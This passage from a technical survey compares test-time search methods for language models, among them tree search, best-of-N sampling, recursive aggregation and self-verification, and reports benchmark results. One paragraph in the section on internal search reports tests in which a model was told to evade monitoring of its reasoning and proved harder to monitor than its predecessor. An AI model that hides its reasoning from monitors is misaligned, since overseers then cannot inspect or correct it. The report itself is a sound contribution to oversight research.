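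Best-of-32 with the same value network scored 54.1% on the Game of 24 with 2,500 tokens, about 30 points below both searches, which used a similar number of tokens. This agrees with the earlier GPT-4 result, where Tree of Thoughts beat 100 sampled chains even when an oracle picked the best one. On GSM8K, best-of-32 scored 53.4% with 3,500 tokens, and the searches beat it by 2 to 3 points with fewer tokens. Ugadiarov and colleagues did not test best-of-N at the larger budgets or compare with a majority vote, so it is unknown how much of ReSCALE's improvement at those budgets repeated sampling would have matched.

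*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* compares the methods more systematically. Each method could generate 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 tokens per problem and returned the answer that a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored highest. To explore less as the tokens run out, the budget-guided version of Monte Carlo tree search multiplies the exploration term by the remaining share of the budget, gives unfinished deep solutions a growing bonus, and opens fewer new branches. The table averages accuracy over the three budgets.

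| Proposer | Test | Repeated sampling | Plain Monte Carlo tree search | Budget-guided version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500, hardest level | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 4.8% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH-500, hardest level | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | MATH-500, hardest level | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
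| Qwen3 32B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Across the 18 combinations of model, test and budget, plain Monte Carlo tree search beat repeated sampling five times, tied twice and lost 11 times. The budget-guided version won 14 times, tied three times and lost once. The proposer and evaluator were the same throughout, so a poor result for one search algorithm does not rule out a better result for another.

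The budgets did not include the reward model's computation, which favours the searches because they need a score for every step. If scoring doubled the computation for a search and added little to that for sampling, the fair comparison would be a search with 10,000 tokens against sampling with 20,000. The budget-guided search would then win only two of the six comparisons.

A further test on university physics shows how much a better evaluator can change the result. No reward model for physics was available, so the researchers had the model finish each partial solution five times and scored it by the share of answers that matched the answer key. With Qwen3 32B, plain Monte Carlo tree search then averaged 32.6%, while repeated sampling averaged 24.0%. The comparison favored the searches because only they used the answer key, which would not be available for a new problem. Still, the result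 suggests that a poor evaluator limited the plain search on mathematics.

Tree search can also waste tokens by generating nearly the same continuation many times. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) converted continuations of the same partial solution into vectors and compared them in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*. On GSM8K, most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Texts about the same problem are bound to be similar, but greater similarity was also associated with fewer distinct final answers.

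Tree search can use fewer tokens if it keeps fewer candidates and generates fewer continuations wherever the proposed next steps resemble each other. With Qwen3 32B on MATH-500, Monte Carlo tree search guided by the model's own token probabilities scored 88% using 134,000 tokens and 50 minutes per problem. With the change, it scored 89% using 14,000 tokens and under six minutes. An ordinary beam search scored 86.7% with 10,000 tokens, so most of the original tree added very little accuracy.

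### Hard problems, easy problems and stronger models

The idea that search helps mainly on hard problems comes from Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They trained a process reward model on attempts by the model they were studying, a version of Google's PaLM 2. A reward model trained on human ratings of GPT-4's solutions had worked badly, because even best-of-N found answers that it wrongly scored high. To measure difficulty, they sampled 2,048 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and sorted the problems into five groups by success rate.

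Snell's lecture slides on the study, *Scaling TestTime Compute*, summarise the results. Beam search was best with small compute budgets, but best-of-N did about as well with large ones. Beam search beat best-of-N on medium and hard problems, but on easy ones it showed signs of over-optimisation, which means finding incorrect solutions that the evaluator scores highly. On the hardest group every method did poorly, as one would expect if those solutions need steps that the model rarely writes. A search that looked several steps ahead before scoring generally did worse because of the extra computation.

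Snell and colleagues nearly outperformed best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation by choosing the best method for each difficulty level. That figure excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less computation.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, repeated the comparison with proposers of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For models below 7 billion parameters, best-of-N was better on easy problems and beam search was better on hard ones. Models with 7 to 32 billion parameters still gained from beam search on hard problems. For the 72-billion-parameter model, best-of-N was best at every level of difficulty. Liu and colleagues suggest that a strong model can choose each step without help. The largest model also had little room to improve, since it already succeeded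 more than 80% of the time on three quarters of the MATH-500 problems.

The evaluator mattered as much as the size of the proposer. Liu and colleagues used several public process reward models, most of them trained on solutions from other language models. With two families of reward model, best-of-N usually beat the searches, which did worse than even a majority vote for Llama 3.1 8B. The searches won with two other families. An unfamiliar style of solution can mislead a reward model, and a search then selects for the reward model's mistakes at every step.

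### When the proposer also rates the steps

Most of these comparisons use a trained evaluator. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the simpler design in which the same model proposes and rates the steps. They gave Monte Carlo tree search and majority voting the same amount of computation per problem.

| Test | Model | One attempt | Majority vote | Monte Carlo tree search |
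|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3 4B | 15.6% | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3 8B | 13.9% | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3 14B | 33.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3 4B | 26.3% | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3 8B | 24.9% | 26.3% | 30.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3 14B | 28.3% | 29.4% | 34.0% |

On the AIME, the search had no overall advantage. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, it beat voting by 3 to 5 points. But voting is a weak baseline for programming because two correct programs are rarely identical, and here it scored less than 2 points higher than a single attempt. Best-of-N with the same evaluator would have been a better test of whether the tree itself helped.

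Xu and colleagues' own method did better than the tree search on five of the six tests and tied with it on the sixth. The method merges parts of different solutions and has the model write executable checks for the problem and its parts. With the 14-billion-parameter model, it scored 49.4% on the AIME and 37.1% on LiveCodeBench.

### Fewer states, but no guarantee of a solution

Unlike any of these wrappers, classical search algorithms can be complete, meaning they always find a solution when one exists. *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared language-model methods with complete algorithms on 100 Game of 24 puzzles, with Qwen2.5 72B as the model.

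| Method | Puzzles solved | States explored |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 17% | 1 |
| Majority vote | 23% | 10 |
| Best-of-N | 27% | 20 |
| Beam search | 35% | 124 |
| Ordinary depth-first search, no language model | 100% | 1,623 |

Beam search solved more puzzles than best-of-N, but it explored six times as many states, so the two methods didn't use the same amount of computation. It explored 92% fewer states than depth-first search but missed nearly two thirds of the solutions. Exploring fewer states didn't reduce computation, because beam search requires calls to a large model for each state and depth-first search requires none.

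Lin and colleagues explore the model's suggestions first and, if these fail, every other legal move. The suggestions affect how soon the search finds a solution, but it can still find solutions that need a move the model left out. This works only where a program can list the legal moves, as in arithmetic puzzles and Blocksworld.

### What separates the wins from the losses

Tree search seems to beat repeated sampling only when the evaluator suits the proposer. Ugadiarov et al. and Snell et al. trained their evaluators on the proposer's own attempts, and both found that search did better with equal or less compute. Liu et al. used evaluators trained on solutions from other models and found that search did worse.

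A suitable evaluator is not enough for search to beat repeated sampling, though. Cinquin and colleagues used one of the reward models with which Liu and colleagues saw search win, but they paired it with a different kind of proposer. Liu and colleagues used general-purpose models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, whereas Cinquin and colleagues used a mathematics specialist that already solved 88% of the MATH problems with best-of-8, which left few more for search to solve. Search did better on the AIME, where the specialist solved less than a fifth of the problems.

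The size of the gain also depends on the kind of step. In the Game of 24, search led by about 30 points using a similar number of tokens, while in written mathematics most matched comparisons differ by less than 5 points. The evaluator in the Game of 24 can try out the remaining numbers. In a written solution, a line can be true and still not help solve the problem, and the evaluator may not be able to detect this until many steps later.

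## What a wrapper adds when the model already searches within one chain of thought

Most of the models in those comparisons wrote each solution straight through, so any backtracking had to come from the wrapper. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, can backtrack on their own. Before answering, they write a long chain of thought in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes give it up.

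### Search inside a single output

Reinforcement learning strengthens this behaviour. The model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, the program rewards the attempts that end correctly, and training makes those attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so an attempt in which the model corrects a mistake gets the same reward as one that was right from the start. Habits such as rechecking a sum or starting again can therefore become more common. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) gives the word "wait" as a typical sign of self-correction.

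On the puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13, such a model might write:

```
9 − 4 = 5 leaves 5, 10 and 13. 5 + 10 + 13 = 28. 10 + 13 − 5 = 18.
That isn't working. Wait, try 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
10 − 4 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.
```

The model has proposed a step, evaluated it by trying the remaining numbers, and backtracked, all without outside code. This is internal search. In external search, a wrapper stores the partial solutions and decides which to continue.

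A wrapper backtracks by sending the model an earlier state without the failed branch. In internal search, the failed branch stays in the context, so the model can avoid repeating the failure and can reuse anything it worked out along the way. By contrast, 100 independent chains may all start with the same bad equation. But in internal search, a wrong assumption also stays in the context and can influence every later attempt. Independent attempts don't pass mistakes to each other, and they can run at the same time.

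A wrapper's scoring rule is also easier to inspect. Anyone can read the evaluator's prompt, and the code can log the score of every state it drops, although the prompt doesn't explain how the model arrives at a particular score. In internal search, the rule for abandoning an approach is in the model's weights, and the written reasoning is an incomplete guide to it. OpenAI reports in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this partly to the model being able to solve problems with fewer written steps. On complex tasks, the model still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed.

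Internal search doesn't keep improving with more computation either. Gu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which longer reasoning eventually stopped helping or even lowered accuracy. Beyond that point, using more computation on a problem means making further attempts.

### Further attempts in sequence or in parallel

Gu and colleagues compared two ways of making those attempts. Parallel sampling is ordinary repeated sampling. Sequential sampling includes either the last solution or all the earlier ones in the context for each new attempt. They tested Gemini 2.5 and open models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME and 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

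Parallel sampling did better with the same number of solutions. A majority vote chose the answer on the AIME, and the number of passed tests chose the program on LiveCodeBench. Sequential sampling simply returned its last solution. Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap:

- **Selection.** They applied the same vote or test-based choice to the sequential solutions. This narrowed the gap on coding but didn't close it. On the AIME, a perfect selector left the gap in place or widened it, so the independent attempts had also reached more correct answers.
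- **Context length.** They put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 62.2% without the extra code and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it. The best of eight attempts scored 77.8% in both cases.
- **Exploration.** They measured how similar the solutions were. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on coding, the average cosine similarity was 0.88 between parallel solutions and about 0.96 between sequential ones. The direction was the same for every model they tested.

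The third explanation fits best. With earlier solutions in the context, the models wrote much less new reasoning and often repeated themselves. On one AIME problem, Qwen3 14B answered 147 instead of the correct 735 in both its seventh and eighth solutions, with nearly the same argument. Gu and colleagues examined this model's attention patterns and found that it was copying from earlier solutions whether or not they were correct.

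Better feedback made the shared context more useful. Sequential sampling caught up with parallel sampling for two of three models when the code reported errors from every test, including the benchmark's hidden tests, which a user with a new problem would not have.

The comparison matched the number of solutions but not the number of tokens, so the sequential attempts, which had shorter reasoning, often used less computation. It also provides little direct evidence about backtracking within one chain of thought, because the code passed on earlier solutions but removed or summarised the reasoning behind them. The model therefore had little record of which approaches it had already tried and rejected.

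### Training a model on whole search trees

A model can also learn to propose and rate branches in one pass while code keeps the branches in separate contexts. In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) call this Tree-Structured Language Modeling. They trained Llama 3 8B on complete search trees, including the failed branches. At each state, the model lists several next steps and ends each with a marker meaning "can be extended", "dead end" or "goal". To make 24 from 4 and 6, it might write 4 + 6 = 10 with the dead-end marker and 4 × 6 = 24 with the goal marker. Code then copies each open branch into its own context and repeats this until the model marks a goal or no open branches remain.

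Each new step therefore depends on the steps that led to it and on the alternatives already listed at the same state, but not on unrelated branches. The markers replace separate evaluator calls.

Kim and colleagues compared this with four other methods that used the same base model. The first trained the model on only a correct path for each problem, the second trained it on the whole search written out as one long text, and the third used reinforcement learning. The fourth ran Tree of Thoughts on the model from the first method and counted a problem as solved if any of the first 100 finished branches was right. Gridworld is a navigation task with walls and pits, and PrOntoQA is the set of artificial logic problems used to test RAP.

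| Task | Tree-structured model | Tree of Thoughts, 100 tries | Search as one text | Reinforcement learning | Correct paths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 100% | 32.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% | 17.0% |
| Gridworld, up to 10 × 10 | 100% | 95.0% | 99.7% | 24.0% | 78.2% |
| Gridworld, up to 20 × 20 | 91.5% | 42.7% | 81.1% | 6.0% | 33.0% |
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| GSM8K | 61.6% | 62.3% | 55.9% | 60.8% | 55.8% |

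The tree-structured model is best compared with the model trained on the search as one text, because both were trained on failed branches. The single-text model solved 47% of the Game of 24 puzzles, while the tree-structured model solved all of them. Keeping every abandoned branch in one context seems to have hurt performance, although the length of the text may have contributed. Tree of Thoughts had a weaker proposer because its model had not been trained on alternatives to the correct path.

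The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the model learned to imitate a search that ordinary code can run exactly. For the Game of 24 and Gridworld, a program can list every legal move, and the training trees came from such lists. But the model also learned to stop when a puzzle had no solution. On 100 such puzzles, it ended the search without an answer 97 times, while the models trained in other ways nearly always gave an invalid answer.

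GSM8K has no such list of moves. Kim and colleagues built its training trees by running Tree of Thoughts with another version of Llama 3 and adding the known solution. With about 1,300 test problems, the differences between the tree-structured model, reinforcement learning and Tree of Thoughts are too small to distinguish from noise. The tree-structured model did improve to 67.2% when it could offer several finished branches for checking, and to 71.1% when the code also allowed ten proposals per state instead of five.

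The method needs problems with checkable solutions to build the training trees, and training costs more because the model has to process every branch.

### Merging candidates instead of pruning them

Pruning a solution throws away everything in it, including any correct steps. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, try to reuse those steps by having the model combine several solutions into a new one. Recursive self-aggregation works as follows:

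1. Sample N complete solutions independently.
2. Draw K of them at random, show them to the model with the problem, and ask for an improved solution.
3. Do this N times to produce a new set of N solutions, which replaces the old set.
4. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Return one of the final solutions at random.

Because no call produces a score, the model has to judge the candidates implicitly in its chain of thought as it writes the new solution. Code controls which candidates the model sees. With K = 1 there is nothing to merge, so the method repeatedly revises one solution.

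The main tests used Qwen3 4B with N = 16, K = 4 and ten rounds, or 160 solutions per problem. Majority voting also used 160 solutions, while repeated revision worked on a single solution for ten rounds. HMMT is another mathematics competition, Reasoning Gym is a collection of generated puzzles, and SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

| Test | One attempt | Repeated revision | Majority vote | One merge | Recursive merging |
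|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 43.9% | 53.3% | 68.3% | 56.5% | 73.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.2% | 39.2% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 47.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 49.6% | 51.4% | not applicable | 51.9% | 56.7% |
| Reasoning Gym, games | 53.9% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| Reasoning Gym, cognition and ARC | 42.3% | 49.2% | 46.1% | 48.6% | 52.0% |
| SuperGPQA | 41.9% | 43.5% | 48.2% | 45.9% | 47.4% |

Recursive merging beat the vote by 4 to 13 percentage points on four of the five tests where voting was possible. However, it used more computation, because every merge also processes four earlier solutions. The AIME and HMMT tests have only 30 problems each, so the 5-point lead on the AIME amounts to one or two problems.

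Venkatraman and colleagues also found gains with models that already reason at length. With the wrapper, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 37.8% to 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Later models have passed that score without this wrapper, including GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI reports 95.0%.

The results suggest that merging helped mainly by spreading correct answers that the model had already found. The share of correct solutions within the set rose, but the share of problems with at least one correct solution in the set stayed about level from round to round on the mathematics tests and fell by 6 to 8% on LiveCodeBench. Merging could in principle also solve a problem that all the original samples got wrong, by joining correct pieces of different attempts, but here it acted more like a better selection method than a way of reaching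 new solutions.

Wrong patterns can spread in the same way. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems. Enlarging the set from 8 to 128 solutions lowered accuracy by 6 points, and dropping the lower-scoring half before each merge reversed the decline.

Training a model to solve problems in one attempt may make it worse at combining several attempts. Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B further with reinforcement learning on single attempts. With recursive merging, the trained model did worse than the original on four of five tests. When they added training problems that came with four candidate solutions to merge, the resulting model beat the original on four of the five.

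### The room left on current models

Models often solve a task on a second independent attempt after failing the first, which would be rare if their internal search were thorough. Buvanesh and colleagues compared success in one attempt (pass@1) with success in at least one of five (pass@5) on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 4, which sets agents difficult tasks in a computer's command line. GPT-6 Astra gained 13.0 percentage points and Claude Fable 5.1 gained 20.9. The benchmark has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, so these gains correspond to about nine and 14 additional tasks.

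These are oracle figures, so choosing among the five attempts could add at most this much. OpenAI reports a score of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark. If five attempts added 13 points to a similar starting score, about 29% of the tasks would remain unsolved. Choosing among finished attempts can't help on those tasks, so a wrapper would have to change what the model attempts, for example by selecting good intermediate steps.

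Switching to a stronger model can raise scores more than retrying does. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Newer models are also leaving less room for improvement on Terminal-Bench 4. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1% and the current leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 67.2%, although its test conditions may differ from OpenAI's.

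### Parallel reasoning in commercial products

Laboratories now sell some of this extra computation as a product feature. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) describes Google's Deep Think mode as using parallel reasoning to explore several hypotheses at once. Gu and colleagues regard Deep Think as parallel sampling within a single answer, where the model writes several independent chains of thought and then gives one solution.

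The published scores don't isolate what the parallel reasoning adds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* compares the February 2026 version of Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31.1%. Gemini 3 Pro belongs to the previous generation, so an unknown part of the difference comes from a better underlying model.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol allow a closer comparison. The model's Ultra mode divides work among several agents. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the benchmark, the model scored 88.8% in its ordinary mode and 91.9% in Ultra mode, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). Ultra mode thus cut failures by a little over a quarter. Unlike a pass@5 figure, this gain doesn't depend on an oracle choosing among attempts.

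Google is also experimenting with searches too large to fit in one chain of thought. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes Computational Discovery, a prototype for scientists that generates and scores thousands of variations of a program in parallel. It builds partly on AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to code and an external check, rather than the model itself, scores the results.

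## How accurately a model ranks its own solutions

Unlike AlphaEvolve, a wrapper working on written mathematics usually has no outside program to score its solutions, so the model has to score them itself. People usually justify this by arguing that checking a solution is easier than producing one.

### The argument that checking is easier

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Computer scientists know this asymmetry from the P versus NP problem, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares it to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory.

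For formal problems, the checker can be a short program. Graph colouring, for example, requires giving each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points share a colour. No known algorithm finds a colouring quickly on every network, but a program can check a proposed colouring by comparing the colours at the two ends of each connection.

Checking a graph colouring generally takes an algorithm fewer steps than finding one. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) doubt that checking is also easier for language models. A model checks a colouring by predicting text that ends in a verdict. If it mostly retrieves approximate matches from its training data, it isn't running the algorithm, so the task that is easier for a program need not be easier for the model.

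*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that long deductions are easier to check than to write, because writing one requires finding a sequence of steps that fit together, while checking it only requires confirming that each step follows. This seems right for a model that works through the steps in writing, although it can still make a mistake at any of them. The argument is weaker for facts, since a model that doesn't know the year of a treaty has little to check a proposed year against.

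Measurements conflict on whether models are better at checking solutions than at writing them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, step by step. They consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. But this standard is easy to beat, because a model that approved every step would get the same figure for both. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* compared accuracy at solving and verifying the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions and programming, and found that models were often worse at verifying.

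### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues ran an early test with GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four tasks: the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld, and Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the names of the actions and objects.

GPT-4 proposed a solution and was then prompted to check it. If GPT-4 judged the solution correct, the loop stopped. If not, the code added the criticism to the history of earlier attempts and prompted GPT-4 for a new solution, up to 15 times. In a second version, a program that never makes mistakes checked the solutions instead and reported the first error it found. A third version gave no feedback and sent GPT-4 the original prompt up to 15 times, until the program accepted an answer.

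| Task | One answer | GPT-4 as critic | Program as critic | 15 samples, program chooses | 15 samples, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 4% |

GPT-4's criticism made the results worse on three of the four tasks, while the program improved all four. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from many guesses and a reliable checker rather than from the feedback. This fits the results for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, but in ordinary Blocksworld the feedback appears to have added 19 percentage points.

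GPT-4's main problem was rejecting correct solutions. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. Its overall accuracy on the Mystery plans was 79.6%, barely above the 79.4% it would have scored by rejecting every plan. On graph colouring, its accuracy was 72.4%, below the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every colouring.

In the Game of 24, GPT-4 judged 87% of proposed solutions correctly, but it accepted 10% of the wrong ones and rejected 21% of the right ones. Some of its verdicts also contradicted its own arithmetic. Of the expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% but approved only 79.1%.

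These results are from a 2023 model, and later work is more favourable. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that self-critique improved planning without an outside checker. The prompt has the model track the state of the world and check each action's preconditions.

GPT-4 was still a useful evaluator in Tree of Thoughts because the search only needed its ratings to put the states in roughly the right order.

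### Ranking error and its two parts

Buvanesh and colleagues directly measure how accurately a model ranks its own solutions. Their ranking error is the share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong solution to a problem in which the wrong solution scores at least as high as the correct one. With three correct solutions and five wrong ones, there are 15 pairs, so three misordered pairs would give a ranking error of 20%. Random scores without ties give an error of 50% on average. Ties count as errors, so an evaluator that gives every solution 10 out of 10 has an error of 100%.

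A model can order the same pair differently each time it scores them. Let p be the probability that it orders a particular pair wrongly. Buvanesh and colleagues split p into two parts:

```
Z = 1 if the pair is in the wrong order, otherwise 0
average of Z  = p
average of Z² = p                  (because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1)
variance of Z = p − p² = p(1 − p)

p = p² + p(1 − p)
    bias   variance
```

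The bias term, p², is the squared bias, since a perfect evaluator would have p = 0. If p = 0.5, the bias and variance terms are both 0.25, because the order is as likely to be wrong as right. If p = 0.9, the bias term is 0.81 and the variance term is only 0.09, because the evaluator makes the same mistake nearly every time.

The natural remedy for inconsistent scores is to score each solution several times and take the average. Suppose a correct solution averages 8 out of 10 and a wrong one averages 7, and each solution's scores have a standard deviation of 2. The table shows how averaging affects this pair and another pair in which the wrong solution has the higher average, assuming normally distributed scores.

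| Average scores | Scorings averaged | Chance of wrong order | Bias term | Variance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 8, wrong 7 | 1 | 36% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Correct 8, wrong 7 | 16 | 8% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Correct 7, wrong 8 | 1 | 64% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Correct 7, wrong 8 | 16 | 92% | 0.85 | 0.07 |

Averaging makes the order more consistent, which removes nearly all of the error in the first pair but makes the mistake almost certain in the second. Repeated scoring can remove random variation, but it can't correct a model that, on average, prefers the wrong solution. The measured bias can still fall at first, as it does in the first pair, because some of the early misorderings were due to chance.

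### Comparing solutions side by side

Presenting the solutions to the model differently can change the average scores. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *V1* that models often gave nearly all solutions high scores when scoring them one at a time. On one programming problem, Qwen3 4B gave 12 of its 16 solutions a perfect 10, though only four were correct. The solution it selected was too slow for large inputs.

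The V1 method shows the model two of its own solutions in one call and asks it to rate each. It first compares every solution with at least two others, then pairs solutions with similar results so far, as in a Swiss chess tournament. A solution's final score is its win rate, with clear wins counting more than narrow ones.

| Test | Model | Scored alone | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | GPT-OSS-20B | 66.1% | 73.3% |
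| CodeContests | Qwen3 4B | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.3% | 33.3% |

On SWE-bench Lite, the model scored eight candidate solutions per issue, seeing only the issue description and the proposed code changes. Scoring them alone helped very little compared with taking the first candidate, which solved 26.3% of the issues.

V1 also did better than rating solutions individually when both methods used the same number of calls, so extra calls can explain at most part of its advantage. With 64 calls, Qwen3 4B solved about 33% of the programming problems when it wrote 32 solutions and rated each once, and about 45% when it wrote 16 and made 48 comparisons. The model still read more text per call when comparing, because each prompt contained two solutions.

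Pairwise comparison introduces new mistakes. For one issue in the web framework Django, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a short, correct fix when it scored each candidate separately, but when it compared them in pairs, it chose a longer change that affected two files and broke something else. Singh and colleagues suggest that a complicated solution can look more thorough next to a simple one.

Buvanesh and colleagues developed a simpler method, SCORPIO, which works with larger groups:

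1. Shuffle the solutions and divide them into groups of four.
2. Show the model each group in one call, and have it compare the solutions and rate each from 1 to 10.
3. Repeat with new random groups.
4. Average each solution's ratings and return the solution with the highest average.

Three rounds for 128 solutions take 96 calls, compared with 384 for scoring each solution separately three times. The calls are longer, but each solution gets more ratings within the same budget, which reduces variance. Scoring several solutions together can also reduce bias, because one solution may reveal a mistake in another.

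GPT-OSS-20B rated a wrong solution to a problem from the HMMT mathematics competition much lower when the solution was grouped with others than when it was rated alone. The problem is to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations. The answer is 1/576, but a solver who assumes that all three numbers are greater than 1 gets 576. Of the model's 128 solutions, 45 gave the right answer and 67 gave 576, so a majority vote would choose the wrong answer. When the model rated one of the wrong solutions alone, it gave a 10 in 19 of 20 trials. In random groups of four, it gave the same solution a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 trials, and the average rating fell from 9.95 to 2.60. One such group included a solution with the answer 1/576, and the model identified the mistaken assumption that the numbers had to be greater than 1.

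This benefit probably depends on how common correct solutions are. With 45 of the 128 solutions correct, a wrong solution has a 73% chance per round of sharing its group with at least one correct solution. If only one solution were correct, that chance would be 2.4%, and most wrong solutions would be compared only with other wrong solutions.

Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5 4B each judge 128 of their own solutions per problem. On HMMT and the Reasoning Gym puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than that of the better of V1 and separate scoring. SCORPIO matched that method's best accuracy with 17% to 41% less compute. On LiveCodeBench's programming problems, all three methods reached about the same accuracy. Groups of eight reduced the variance faster but increased the bias on LiveCodeBench, possibly because comparing so many programs at once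 is harder.

The two studies reached different conclusions about whether choosing pairs carefully works better than pairing at random. Singh and colleagues found that V1's tournament scored 76.3% on LiveCodeBench and random pairing 72.5%, a difference of five problems out of 131. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairing reduced the variance faster, probably because the tournament pairs solutions with similar scores, which are harder to tell apart. The tournament had lower bias on LiveCodeBench but higher bias on HMMT with GPT-OSS-20B. With larger budgets, random pairing had a similar or lower total ranking error.

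Group scoring also works on partial solutions. Every 2,048 tokens, Buvanesh and colleagues had the model estimate each attempt's chance of reaching a correct answer within its remaining token budget, and the code dropped the lowest-rated quarter. Rating each partial solution three times instead of once raised final accuracy by 2 to 6 points. On LiveCodeBench, the search with GPT-OSS-20B scored 10 points higher than the better of two alternatives, one guided by token probabilities and the other by a trained scorer.

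### Getting more information from each score

An evaluator that writes only a single score discards information about how close it was to choosing another. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose a model rates two solutions from 1 to 5. It assigns 90% to a score of 5 and 10% to a score of 4 for the first solution, and 60% and 40% for the second. The solutions tie if each gets its most likely score, which is 5 for both, but their average scores are 4.9 and 4.6.

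The test used two attempts to speed up a database query without changing its output. One attempt was correct and included a proper check of its result, while the other was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the pair 100 times with each method.

| Scoring method | Correct solution higher | Tie | Wrong solution higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
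| Average score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

If coin flips had settled its ties, the first method would have chosen correctly about 56 times. The average over 20 levels was a real improvement on that, but it put the wrong solution first in 23 trials, which the first method never did.

Kwok and colleagues then measured how often the model ranked a successful attempt above a failed one on Terminal-Bench 2, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark. Accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with 16. They also had the model judge three things separately: whether the attempt met every requirement, whether its output had the right form, and whether the logs were free of errors. Combining the three judgments gave 78.3% accuracy, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each one alone.

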